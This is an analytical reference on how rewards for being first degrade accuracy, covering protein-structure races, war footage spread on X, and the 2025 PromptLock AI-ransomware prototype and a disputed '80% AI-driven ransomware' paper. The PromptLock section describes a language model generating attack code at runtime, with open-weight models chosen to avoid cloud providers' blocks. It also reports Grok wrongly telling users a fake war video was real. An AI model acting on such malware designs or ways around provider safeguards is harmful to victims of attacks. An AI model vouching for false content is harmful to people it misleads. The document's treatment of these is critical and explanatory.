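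They combined three measures of quality. Resolution measures how much detail the X-ray data contain. R-free measures how well the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it. The third counts places where the protein's backbone bends at improbable angles, which usually indicates a mistake. None of these depends on how interesting the protein is or who studied it.

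Hill and Stein then predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Structures near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than those near the bottom (the 10th). Teams also finished the top structures more than two months faster, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average).

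Adjusting for a protein's size, which strongly predicts how hard it is to study, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to promising proteins being harder. Structural genomics groups provide stronger evidence. These publicly funded teams were meant to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and had less reason to care about being first. Only 19% of their structures led to a published paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. Their work on unpromising proteins was similar in quality to other scientists' work, but as proteins became more promising, quality fell much faster among the scientists competing for publication. Based on this comparison, Hill and Stein attribute a drop in quality of 0.4 standard deviations to competition.

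They prefer this estimate and consider it conservative. Quality fell somewhat even in the structural genomics groups, either because promising proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture or because these groups also felt some competition.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project with a likely rival said they would finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined no rival. The group with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on an overall index of planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. These stated intentions are weaker evidence than the archive, but they point in the same direction.

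Hill and Stein found that later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, judging by the best version of each protein that anyone eventually deposited. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually meant growing a new crystal and starting again. They estimated the total cost of this repeated work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on which repeats they counted and whether each cost $80,000 or $160,000.

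The lower part of that range is easier to defend. The highest figure counts all 54,816 repeated structures, but only about 20,000 of them improved on the original. Counting only those 20,000 gives at most $3.3 billion, and even this assumes that nobody would have repeated the work without the race.

A rushed protein structure is usually imprecise rather than false, so these results don't show how often a rushed war post is wrong. But they do show that people take less care when they fear a rival, even trained scientists whose work a public archive will score. The repairs were also possible only because another laboratory could make its own crystal, whereas an outsider can't recreate a company's logs.

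### How much scientists lose by coming second

The incentive to rush depends on what a team loses by publishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which a team had already deposited its structure of a protein when a rival's structure of the same protein became public. The losing teams had finished their work, so any difference in reward between winners and losers mostly reflects who published first.

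The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, which splits the two papers' combined citations 56 to 44. Most of the gap arose because losing papers appeared in less prominent journals. Within the same journal, the gap was only 4%. Losing papers whose structures came out within about a month of the winner's had no citation penalty. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, it received only 46% of their combined citations.

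Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected much worse outcomes from races than the data show. Imagining that they had just finished a promising project, they on average put the chance that another team would publish first at 27%, compared with about 3% in the data, and expected that losing would reduce their citations by 59%.

| | What scientists expected | All projects in the data | Projects most like the survey's |
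|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| Chance that the losing paper is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough measure of how much a scientist should worry. By this measure, scientists expected to lose 16% of citations, but the actual loss was about 1% or less. Some of the gap may come from rivals that the archive can't identify, such as a paper on a related protein. An exaggerated fear of being second can still make people rush as much as a real penalty would, and accurate information about past races might be an easy way to slow them down.

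Accounts that cover wars may have more reason to worry about being second, since interest in their stories can fade much faster, but none of these studies measures how much they lose by it.

### When someone else holds the evidence

In the newsroom models, an outlet that waits or investigates can expect to confirm a story if it is true, but in an AI incident, whoever holds the evidence may never release the records. The calculations below were made for this reference and use invented payoffs.

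Suppose a reporter has an unverified claim that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice. Publishing now brings 4, a false report costs 6, and the reporter thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true. Publishing is worth

4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1

The alternative is to wait and publish only if the company's records confirm the claim. A verified story is also worth 4. If *d* is the chance that the company releases the evidence, waiting is worth

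0.5 × *d* × 4 = 2*d*

If the company always releases its records, waiting is worth 2, so the reporter waits. If the chance of release, *d*, is below 0.5, publishing is better, even though this reporter fears errors, has no rival and loses nothing by waiting. A more confident reporter needs a higher chance of release to make waiting worthwhile.

| Reporter's confidence in the claim | Value of publishing now | Chance of release above which waiting is better |
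|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 67% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 88% |

A rival would give the 50% reporter more reason to publish immediately. If competition reduced the average value of a verified story from 4 to 3, waiting would be worth 1.5*d*, and the reporter would publish immediately whenever *d* was below two thirds instead of one half. But if *d* is 0.2, the reporter publishes immediately with or without a rival. So when a company rarely releases its records, a fast report is weak evidence that the reward for being first led the reporter to publish quickly.

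Harsher penalties can prevent these early reports, but they can also suppress true ones. If the penalty for a false report were 8 instead of 6, publishing a claim with a 50% chance of being true would gain nothing on average, and any chance of a release by the company would make waiting better. If the company then released nothing, the public would never hear the claims that were true. Penalizing war accounts does less of this harm because an analyst can usually check the clip and post it later.

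Clear labeling might do better than either choice. Suppose a report plainly says that the company hasn't confirmed the claim, and it gains only 3 but loses 2 if the claim is false. With a 0.5 chance that the claim is false, the report is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, as much as waiting for a company that always releases its evidence. This depends on readers noticing the label and on other accounts keeping it when they repeat the story.

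### What a company's silence tells outsiders

A company is likely to release evidence more readily when it clears the company. Suppose it does so for 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. It then stays silent on 20% of false claims and 80% of true ones. If a claim was 50% likely to be true before the company had a chance to respond, silence raises the probability to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

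Privacy law, a court case or a security investigation may also keep a company silent. If these constraints make silence equally likely whether a claim is true or false, outsiders can't use it to judge the claim. If a company confirms real faults but ignores rumors, its silence is evidence against a claim.

| Chance of release if the claim is false | Chance of release if it is true | Probability that a 50% claim is true after silence |
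|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 20% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |

Outsiders therefore need to know how the company has responded to earlier claims, both true and false, before they infer anything from its silence. They seldom know this, since they may never learn which of the claims it ignored were true. They also need to be careful when interpreting records the company releases, because it chooses which ones to show.

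The figures in the table also affect the reporter's decision. Only evidence about true claims leads to a verified story, so for a reporter who waits for confirmation, *d* is the chance that the evidence is released if the claim is true. In the first row, *d* is 20%, and waiting is worth only 0.4.

But the reporter could instead ask the company for a response, set a deadline and publish if none comes. In the first row, the company stays silent half the time. The claim is then 80% likely to be true, and publishing it is worth 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. A tenth of the time, the company confirms the claim and the story is worth 4. In the remaining cases it disproves the claim, and the reporter drops the story at no cost. This approach is worth

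0.5 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.8

compared with 1 for publishing immediately. It remains better unless the delay reduces the value of the story by more than a third. If silence tells the reporter nothing, as in the third row, a deadline is worth only 1.2, and losing just 6% of the story's value is enough to make immediate publication better. The reward for being first is therefore most likely to decide the timing when the company rarely answers and its silence means nothing.

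## War footage on X and Telegram

X began paying some accounts based on the attention their posts drew a few months before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The wars since then are the best available test of whether the payments made people careless about verification.

Twitter used to give a blue checkmark to public figures and news organizations after vetting them. Under Elon Musk, anyone could buy one for $8 a month after a cursory identity check, and X ranked subscribers' posts higher in search results and replies. Only subscribers could receive a share of advertising revenue.

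Much of the raw footage came from Telegram, a messaging app that both Hamas and the Israeli military used to publish material. EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, describes how people copied unverified clips from Telegram to X, often with incorrect analysis. Some of these people had "OSINT" in their account names. In 404 Media's *‘Verified’ OSINT Accounts Are Destroying the Israel-Palestine Information Ecosystem*, an established analyst known as Obretix dismisses such accounts as "self promoting aggregators" who post thousands of times for a share of the revenue.

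### Who gained an audience in October 2023

Researchers at the University of Washington collected posts about the war that were published in its first three days and had at least 500 likes, then added up the views for each account. Seven accounts, which the researchers called the "new elites" of X, got far more views than the six leading accounts of traditional news organizations. Gizmodo's *Meet the ‘New Elites’ Who Control Twitter’s Israel-Hamas News* reports the total views, and CTech's *X factor* gives the average views per post. Dividing the totals by the averages gives the approximate number of posts.

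| | Seven "new elites" | Six news accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 3.2 million | 298.1 million | 0.01 |
| Total views | 1.6 billion | 112 million | 14 |
| Average views per post | 872,000 | 376,000 | 2.3 |
| Posts in the sample | about 1,800 | about 300 | 6 |

The seven accounts' posts did better individually, but most of the gap came from how many they published. An analyst who checks a story therefore starts late on it and also loses time in which a less careful account publishes several others.

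Payment is only one possible reason for their reach. Musk had replied to six of the seven accounts and recommended two of them, @sentdefender and @WarMonitors, for news of the war. In May 2023, both had spread a false report of an explosion near the White House. Mario Nawfal, who runs another of the seven, told Gizmodo that he left out links to his sources because X showed posts with links to fewer people.

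Stefan Tompson founded Visegrad 24, whose account had 370 million views in the three days. He agreed that posting unverified news was risky, but said that "if it’s not us, you’ll have someone far worse doing it." An analyst in the two-analyst game could make the same argument, since waiting doesn't stop the rival from publishing.

The University of Washington study measured reach but not accuracy. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, studied false posts. For *'Verified' Users on X Account for 73 Percent of the Most Viral*, Brewster, Howard and Schimmel (2023) chose ten false or unsubstantiated claims about the war and found the 25 posts with the most engagement for each. Verified accounts had written 186 of the 250 posts, or 74%.

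Gizmodo reported that verified users produced 74% of the misinformation on X, but the figure covers only the most popular posts about ten claims. There is also no equivalent figure for accurate posts. X promoted verified accounts, so they may have written three quarters of the most popular accurate posts too.

A larger investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center covered the first month of the war. It started from more than 200 claims that fact-checkers had found misleading and identified 2,000 posts from verified accounts that repeated those claims. These posts had half a billion views. Forty accounts with over 100,000 followers each had posted at least three of them. Together, these 40 accounts gained nearly 5 million followers that month, growing roughly 40% to about 17 million.

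Reliable sources also gain followers during a war. According to DFRLab's *In Israel-Hamas conflict, social media become tools of propaganda and disinformation* (2023), the Israeli news channel N12 grew from 606,000 to 630,000 subscribers. Repeated errors didn't stop accounts in ProPublica's sample of 40 from growing. But ProPublica didn't compare them with similar accounts that posted nothing false, so their growth doesn't prove that false posts attracted more followers than accurate ones. X appeared to have taken action against only seven of the 40.

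On October 29, 2023, X stopped sharing revenue from any post that a Community Note had corrected. Musk said the aim was to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism." But about 80% of the posts in ProPublica's sample had no note. Even after X updated the notes system in late October, fewer than a third of new false posts received one, so the rule would have missed most false posts. Notes tended to appear on more popular posts, which had about 300 million of the whole sample's half a billion views, so the rule could affect a larger share of the revenue than of the posts.

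### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

X's payments can't explain the best-known error of that month, because established newsrooms made it. Shortly before 7 p.m. on October 17, 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. (ProPublica misdates it to October 14.) Gaza's Hamas-controlled health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and soon said at least 500 people had died. The *New York Times* led with the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say." At that point the Israeli military had said only that it was investigating.

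Other posts that evening seemed to confirm the ministry's claim. Hananya Naftali, who had worked on the Israeli prime minister's social media, wrote that Israel's air force had hit a Hamas base inside the hospital. He then deleted the post and said he had relied on a news report. Readers who took his post as an admission were counting the same claim twice, much as outlets do in Shahanaghi's copycat effect. The Hamas-affiliated Quds News Network posted a screenshot in which the Israeli military appeared to announce the strike in advance. ProPublica found that the image came from a Facebook page with no connection to the military. More than half a million people saw the network's post, and two months later it still had no Community Note.

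Later that evening the Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, which denied responsibility. Israel's official X account posted a video as evidence but removed it after a journalist noticed that its timestamp was later than the explosion. By then the *Times* had replaced "strike" with "blast" in its headline.

Photographs taken in daylight on October 18 showed burned cars and a small crater in the hospital's parking area, with the surrounding buildings still standing. This didn't look like the damage from a large Israeli bomb. Bellingcat, a group known for careful open-source investigations, located the crater in the hospital grounds. The United States government said the same day that it did not believe Israel was responsible.

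The BBC acknowledged that one of its correspondents had been wrong to speculate on air that an Israeli strike was the likely cause. On October 23 the *Times* published an editors' note saying that its early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. The newspaper had attributed the claim to Palestinians from the start, so attribution alone had not warned readers enough.

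Slower work also produced mistakes. Israeli officials and several news organizations relied on an Al Jazeera video that seemed to show a Palestinian rocket failing in midair just before the hospital explosion. On October 24 the *Times* concluded that the object had come from Israel and had exploded about two miles from the hospital, so it was probably unrelated. This finding removed one piece of evidence for a misfired rocket but did not show that Israel had hit the hospital.

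Human Rights Watch concluded in November 2023 that the likely cause was a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian armed groups use, and called for a full investigation. The research group Forensic Architecture has disputed important parts of Israel's account. The death toll is also uncertain. The health ministry later put it at 471, while American intelligence agencies estimated between 100 and 300.

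Public footage could narrow the possible causes of the explosion but couldn't establish which was correct. Authorities in Gaza controlled the site and any weapon fragments, Israel had the radar data and recordings from its drones, and each had a strong interest in the answer. This helps explain why people turned to independent analysts. CTech's *Open season for open source intel* observes that few people abroad believed the Israeli military's videos about the explosion, while OSINT accounts seemed objective. But Brookings warned at the time that an account can call itself OSINT while selecting only the evidence that suits one side.

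### Old footage of Iran's attack in April 2024

When Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel on the weekend of April 13, 2024, one widely shared video showed frightened people crouching behind a wall as lights crossed the night sky. Self-described OSINT accounts presented it as footage of the attack. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that it had been filmed at a gas station in the Israeli city of Sderot in July 2023. *Digital 'sleuths' fuel misinformation after Iran strikes* (McCarthy and Chopra, 2024) reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, found nearly three dozen false or misleading images and videos of the attack, which together had more than 37 million views on X within hours.

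In this case, anyone could have found the evidence from the start by looking for an earlier copy of the video. SprinterFactory, an anonymous account that often changed its name, was one of the main accounts that promoted it. An account called Sprinter had already shared 20 of the debunked claims in ProPublica's study of the Gaza war, and its following had grown by 60% to about 500,000. X temporarily restricted Sprinter, which later disappeared, but it had already directed followers to a backup. If the same person ran Sprinter and SprinterFactory, they kept their audience despite losing an account to the penalty.

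Some people and organizations shared false footage for reasons other than followers or advertising money. Iranian state media used old video of wildfires in Chile to exaggerate the damage in Israel, which a government would have reason to do even if X paid nobody.

The false posts also hurt careful analysts. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, told AFP that a recently created account with "OSINT" in its title was generally safe to dismiss. Many credible researchers had stopped using the word for their own work. Misuse by others had made the shared name less useful to them, and this kind of collective loss could turn the two-analyst game into a real prisoner's dilemma.

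### AI-generated videos of the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with attacks on Israel, Gulf states and American bases. 404 Media (2026) notes that for a decade, people had passed off the same three clips from the military video game *Arma 3* as combat footage at the start of each new conflict. Now anyone could generate a new scene with AI in minutes. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found one fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts. Another fake video, of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire, had tens of millions of views. X's chatbot, Grok, told some users who asked about the Tel Aviv video that it was real.

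Some fakes imitated the material investigators use to check other claims. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a satellite image that appeared to show severe damage to the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. BBC Verify compared it with a public satellite image from February 2025 and found three vehicles parked in exactly the same places in both. Google's watermark detector also indicated that one of the company's AI tools had made or edited the picture. Fakes also made people suspicious of genuine evidence, and EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that within five days people were calling real images fake.

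X's rule against earning money from undisclosed AI-generated war videos took effect on March 3, but X did not ban the videos themselves. X said it would find violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools.

Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, tested how many posts the notes would have caught in the days before the rule began. They found 11 posts, with 36 million views in total, that had visible notes about unlabeled or misleading AI-generated material. Another 38 proposed notes, on posts with 47 million views, had not received enough ratings to appear. Notes alone would have caught posts with about 43% of the combined views. Metadata might have revealed some of the others, but many files don't contain it, and people can remove it.

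About a week after the announcement, *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (Chopra, Dubey and Pestre) reported that such videos were still spreading. One subscriber had ignored a personal request from X's head of product, Nikita Bier, to label the Burj Khalifa video, and the post had passed 2 million views. X didn't answer when AFP asked how many accounts had lost their payments.

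ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) followed two coordinated networks, totaling 41 identified accounts, until March 27. One continued to post unlabeled AI-generated scenes of captured American soldiers and ruined Israeli cities. X removed many accounts from both networks, though ISD couldn't tell whether X knew they were connected.

So the rule didn't end the practice, but it may have reduced it. Nobody has estimated how many fake videos would have appeared without the rule, and the number would have changed anyway as the fighting changed. The rule also didn't seem to cover video game footage. Gizmodo points to a clip with over 7 million views, captioned as a fight between an Iranian plane and an American ship, that didn't appear to be AI-generated.

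In April 2026 X acted more directly against the rush to publish. Social Media Today reports that the company cut payments to accounts that mostly repost other people's material and planned another cut of 20%. Bier also proposed a permanent deduction for accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post. These accounts would lose money for advertising that they were first, but they could avoid the deduction by dropping the word and posting just as quickly.

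### The battlefield examples in Teagan's paper

Teagan offers three examples from Ukraine as evidence for the model in which analysts race to post first, but they are much weaker evidence than the studies of X. Madyar's Birds, the Ukrainian drone unit, films its own strikes, so it knows where and when it made each video, and no rival has the recording unless the unit shares it. We can therefore learn little from its popularity about analysts who must choose between checking a clip and posting it first.

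The second example, the account Kavkazfighter, would count against the idea that speed always beats verification. Teagan describes it as a volunteer project that gained a large following by checking other people's videos and adding maps. But the article the paper cites for this, by Grapek in The New Arab (2025), is about misleading OSINT accounts in the Middle East and never mentions Kavkazfighter. Teagan also presents the account as "empirical validation" of the model's claims about networks, but the two results stop after the numbers 320 and 42, with no units or data.

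The third example is a supposed race on March 4, 2024, to show the first destroyed Abrams, a tank that the United States had given to Ukraine. Teagan cites an article that doesn't mention the tank and dates from May 2023, several months before the first Abrams reached Ukraine. The March 4 date is also doubtful, because news organizations were already reporting footage of a destroyed Abrams on about February 26.

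Even if the date were right, the story wouldn't show that posting first is rewarded. In Teagan's account, Telegram channels first posted blurry videos, and a Russian unit later released a verified clip, which gained 2.3 million views. Teagan concludes that the first channel to post "dominated attention" but gives a view count only for the later, verified clip. The paper's graph of viewers losing interest in repeated tank videos isn't evidence of this either, because Teagan labels the curve hypothetical.

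### What fast and open reporting got right

Teagan cites a May 2023 Scientific American article, *Amid War in Ukraine, Open-Source Intelligence Investigators Need Better Ethics*, in which Lakomy, an open-source investigator, criticizes the field but credits it with real achievements. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, analysts used public videos and satellite images to track the build-up of Russian troops while Moscow denied planning to attack. They later identified suspected war criminals and counted destroyed equipment. 404 Media reported in 2023 that Bellingcat had documented Russia's use of cluster munitions in urban areas early in the war. According to The New Arab, investigators have also used geolocation to identify places in Gaza and the West Bank where Israeli soldiers destroyed civilian infrastructure, which may help in future court cases.

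Bellingcat built its reputation on rigor, which shows that careful work can attract a large audience. But it takes on few investigations and may spend days or months on each, which an account that covers every explosion can't do.

Publishing quickly is sometimes worth the risk of error. A missile warning is useless after the missile lands, and in Ukraine many people follow Telegram channels that report the paths of drones and missiles within minutes. But false warnings also do harm. Factal's *Overcoming OSINT overload during chaotic events like the Israel-Hamas conflict* describes how air raid sirens in northern Israel, three days after the Hamas attack, led to reports that more fighters were arriving by paraglider. Israeli, Palestinian, Lebanese, Iranian and Iraqi outlets spread the story for an hour before the Israeli military said it was false. Factal sells verified alerts, so it has a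 commercial reason to emphasize such mistakes, but it sensibly advises that analysts can publish quickly if they state plainly what is not yet known.

Because the footage is public, strangers can also correct it. AFP could trace the Sderot video without SprinterFactory's cooperation, and BBC Verify could check the *Tehran Times* satellite image without an explanation from the paper. But corrections often arrive late and reach fewer people. In ProPublica's sample, the typical note in early November 2023 took just over five hours to appear. False posts with notes had about five times as many views as the notes, though ProPublica cautions that X's figures undercount views of notes.

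Lakomy mainly criticizes investigators for seldom asking whether they should publish what they find. When classified American documents leaked on the chat platform Discord in 2023, many OSINT accounts rushed to share uncensored copies. Some declared the documents genuine or fake within hours without offering evidence. Bellingcat and the *Washington Post* later investigated the leak and removed sensitive details. In another case, investigators looking into a war crime in Ukraine published the identity and address of an innocent man.

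Lakomy therefore asks investigators to consider what, how and when they share, and to start from the principle of doing no harm. Better verification would have protected the innocent man, but publishing genuine secrets would still not have been safe. A platform that rewards only accuracy could even encourage people to publish true information that puts someone in danger.

### How much of this money explains

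In May 2023, two months before X began sharing advertising revenue, Lakomy was already complaining about a race to publish. The article attributed the race to the power of "likes" and quoted another analyst, H. I. Sutton, who joked that the main qualification for OSINT work was "being fast to download videos" from Telegram. X's payments therefore can't have started the race, though they may have intensified it.

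The strongest claims about money come from X itself. During the Iran war, Bier said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI-generated war videos were trying to "game monetization." The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* quotes his example of a man in Pakistan who was running 31 hacked accounts. All of them had taken names such as "Iran War Monitor" on February 27, the day before the strikes began. Someone who prepares dozens of accounts this way is probably seeking money or influence rather than making an honest mistake in a hurry.

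Bier was in a position to know, because X can see who applies for payment. But outsiders can't check the 99% figure, and X had an interest in describing the problem as one its new rule would solve. ISD studied two of the networks in detail and could not tell whether their motives were financial or ideological. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat had shared posts from one of them, but ISD found no other sign that a state was involved.

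The amounts X pays are also uncertain. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that X might pay $8 to $12 for every million views by verified users. The larger of ISD's two networks had 772 million views in a month. Even if all of those views came from verified users, the network would have earned only about $6,200 to $9,300 at that rate, or $270 to $400 for each of its 23 accounts. That could still be attractive in a country with low wages, particularly to someone who ran many accounts.

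Other evidence suggests the rate could be much higher. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who posts provocative opinions rather than war footage. X typically paid him between $3,000 and $10,000 a month. At Graham's rate, he would have needed at least 250 million views by verified users to earn $3,000. Unless his audience was enormous, X paid him far more per view than Graham estimated.

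Comparing X before and after July 2023 wouldn't isolate the effect of payment. Musk had already cut the teams that dealt with false posts, and the subscription that allowed an account to earn money also made its posts more visible. A false post from a verified account might have been written for political reasons and become popular because of the ranking system.

X's old payment rules allow a better test. Subscribers who met the other conditions could earn money only once they passed 5 million views in three months. If payment makes people careless, false posts should be more common among accounts just above that threshold than among those just below it. A small difference wouldn't show that the payments had no effect, since accounts below the threshold may have been chasing views to qualify. X could run this comparison from its own records, but it has never published which accounts it paid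 or how much they received.

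## Two claims about AI-driven ransomware

Security companies also compete for attention, which brings them customers rather than advertising revenue. In 2025, two claims spread widely about AI and ransomware, software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so criminals can demand payment. The antivirus company ESET announced one about a day after finding the evidence for it. The other came from a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. They had no apparent rival to beat, but their error was much larger and lasted much longer than ESET's.

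### PromptLock

In August 2025 a team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering was finishing a study of whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contains written instructions instead of ready-made attack code. A language model turns the instructions into code while the program runs, so the code differs each time. The team tested the prototype in isolated environments and gave it no way to break into a computer or spread to others.

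During final testing, the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a public site that scans files with many antivirus products. Security companies search the uploads for new threats. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team had not clearly marked the files as academic work. ESET found the files, named the program PromptLock and announced it.

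| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| By August 25 | The NYU team uploads its prototype to VirusTotal |
| August 25 | ESET finds the files |
| August 26 | ESET announces "the first known AI-powered ransomware" |
| August 27 | ESET issues a press release |
| Same week | The NYU team publishes its paper |
| August 28 or the following week | The NYU team contacts ESET |
| September 3 | ESET adds an update to its original post |
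| September 5 | CyberScoop publishes the NYU team's account |

ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the date of discovery, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* gives the date of the announcement. Accounts differ on when NYU contacted ESET. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* puts it two days after the announcement, while Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) puts it in the same week as ESET's update. If NYU's date is right, ESET corrected its post about six days after NYU contacted it.

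### What ESET said and what others reported

ESET (2025) wrote in its original post that nobody had spotted PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET's press release (2025) also called it a proof of concept, but the headline announced "the first AI-powered ransomware" without that qualification, and the opening paragraph described "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate."

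Some coverage went further, such as Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, which added the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models." After NYU came forward, several outlets exaggerated ESET's mistake. Tom's Hardware and CyberScoop (in *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*) both wrote that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild", meaning in use by real attackers. CyberScoop did so even though ESET had told CyberScoop's reporters in August that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. iTnews wrote that ESET had attributed the files to malicious actors.

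Md Raz, the study's lead author, told iTnews that the episode showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts." That overstates it. ESET had correctly guessed what kind of program it was but didn't know who had written it.

The prototype's authors held the evidence on that point. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight (downloadable) model from OpenAI, so OpenAI had no logs of the prompts. Raz and colleagues chose such models partly because cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the accounts that make them. Outsiders can't read the prompts in most AI incidents, but PromptLock's were inside the program. ESET could therefore establish what the program was designed to do, but not who had designed it or why.

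The prompts included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator. This suggested that the ransomware was not part of a working criminal operation, since a criminal who wanted to be paid was unlikely to have the ransom sent there. ESET mentioned the address in its press release but drew no conclusion from it.

### What a private inquiry would have cost

According to CyberScoop, ESET knew nothing about the uploader except that they were in the United States. It could have asked VirusTotal to pass on a message, or asked American university groups that study AI and malware whether the files were theirs. A search for the paper might have found nothing, because ESET's announcement led the NYU team to go public sooner than planned. The team responded quickly once the story made the news, but a private inquiry would have reached fewer people and could easily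 have failed.

A few days' delay would have done the public very little harm. ESET knew of no victims, and it could have updated its products to detect the files without issuing a press release.

The delay could have hurt ESET more. Other companies search VirusTotal, and one of them might have announced the discovery first. Raz told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus products had flagged the program, so rivals may not have noticed it, but ESET couldn't count on that. A reply from NYU would also have made the story less valuable, because ESET would have been announcing a university's research project rather than its own discovery of a new threat. A war analyst who confirms a video can still post it, but ESET had reason to suspect that checking would leave it with a less newsworthy story.

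The first-mover reward could explain the one-day gap between discovery and announcement, but so could ESET's stated goal in publishing the details, which was to raise awareness among defenders.

Without delaying publication, ESET could also have called PromptLock a prototype of unknown origin in the headline and asked the author to get in touch. It would still have been first, and news outlets would have had more trouble turning the story into one about criminals.

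NYU could have prevented the confusion even more easily by putting the laboratory's name in the file. According to its paper, the team released "no usable ransomware samples", yet ESET listed seven PromptLock files for Windows and Linux that it had obtained from a public site. Both can be true if the files didn't work outside the laboratory, as iTnews reported. The confusion also brought the team publicity. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" and told CyberScoop that presenting the program as in the wild had "really made coverage widespread."

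### Whether PromptLock was the first

In its September 3 update, ESET said that its findings "remain valid" and that the files were still "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware." This is defensible if ransomware means any program with the right abilities, whoever wrote it, and AI-powered means that a model writes the attack code as the program runs. Raz and colleagues cite two earlier examples that each meet only one part of this definition: a study in which language models produced working ransomware in advance, and BlackMamba, a prototype in which a model wrote code as the program ran, but to record keystrokes.

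The word "case" is harder to defend, because it suggests there was a victim. The OECD monitor's entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), classes PromptLock as an AI hazard rather than an AI incident because it had harmed no one. In the same month, the AI developer Anthropic reported real misuse by a criminal who had used its Claude model to extort at least 17 organizations.

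Several publications corrected their stories. The Hacker News (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine added the program's academic origin to their original articles, and Tom's Hardware published a new article. After September 3, the ESET post also had a correction at the top. Readers who saw only the first headline in August would have missed these corrections.

### How a working paper arrived at 80%

The other claim was about real attacks. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim in its subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan and two at Safe Security. The paper, dated April 10, 2025, reports 2,811 ransomware attacks and links 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

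The paper labeled eight groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven, without examining individual attacks for signs of AI. If one member of LockBit, the largest group, had used a chatbot to translate an email, this method would count all 815 of LockBit's attacks as AI-driven.

The table combines the paper's figures for 2024 with the sources it cites beside each group's name.

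| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled | Source cited beside the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of detecting the group |
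| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security company's report calling the group AI-powered |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272** | |

The paper cites only a US government advisory for each of four groups, which together account for three quarters of the supposedly AI-enabled attacks. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that none of the advisories mention AI. The source for Akira is a forecast, which can't show what the group did in 2024. The source for FunkSec is the most relevant, but the group's 74 attacks are less than 3% of the total. For a longer list of 29 criminal and state-backed groups, the paper also cites a Microsoft report and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it doesn't state which source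 supports which name.

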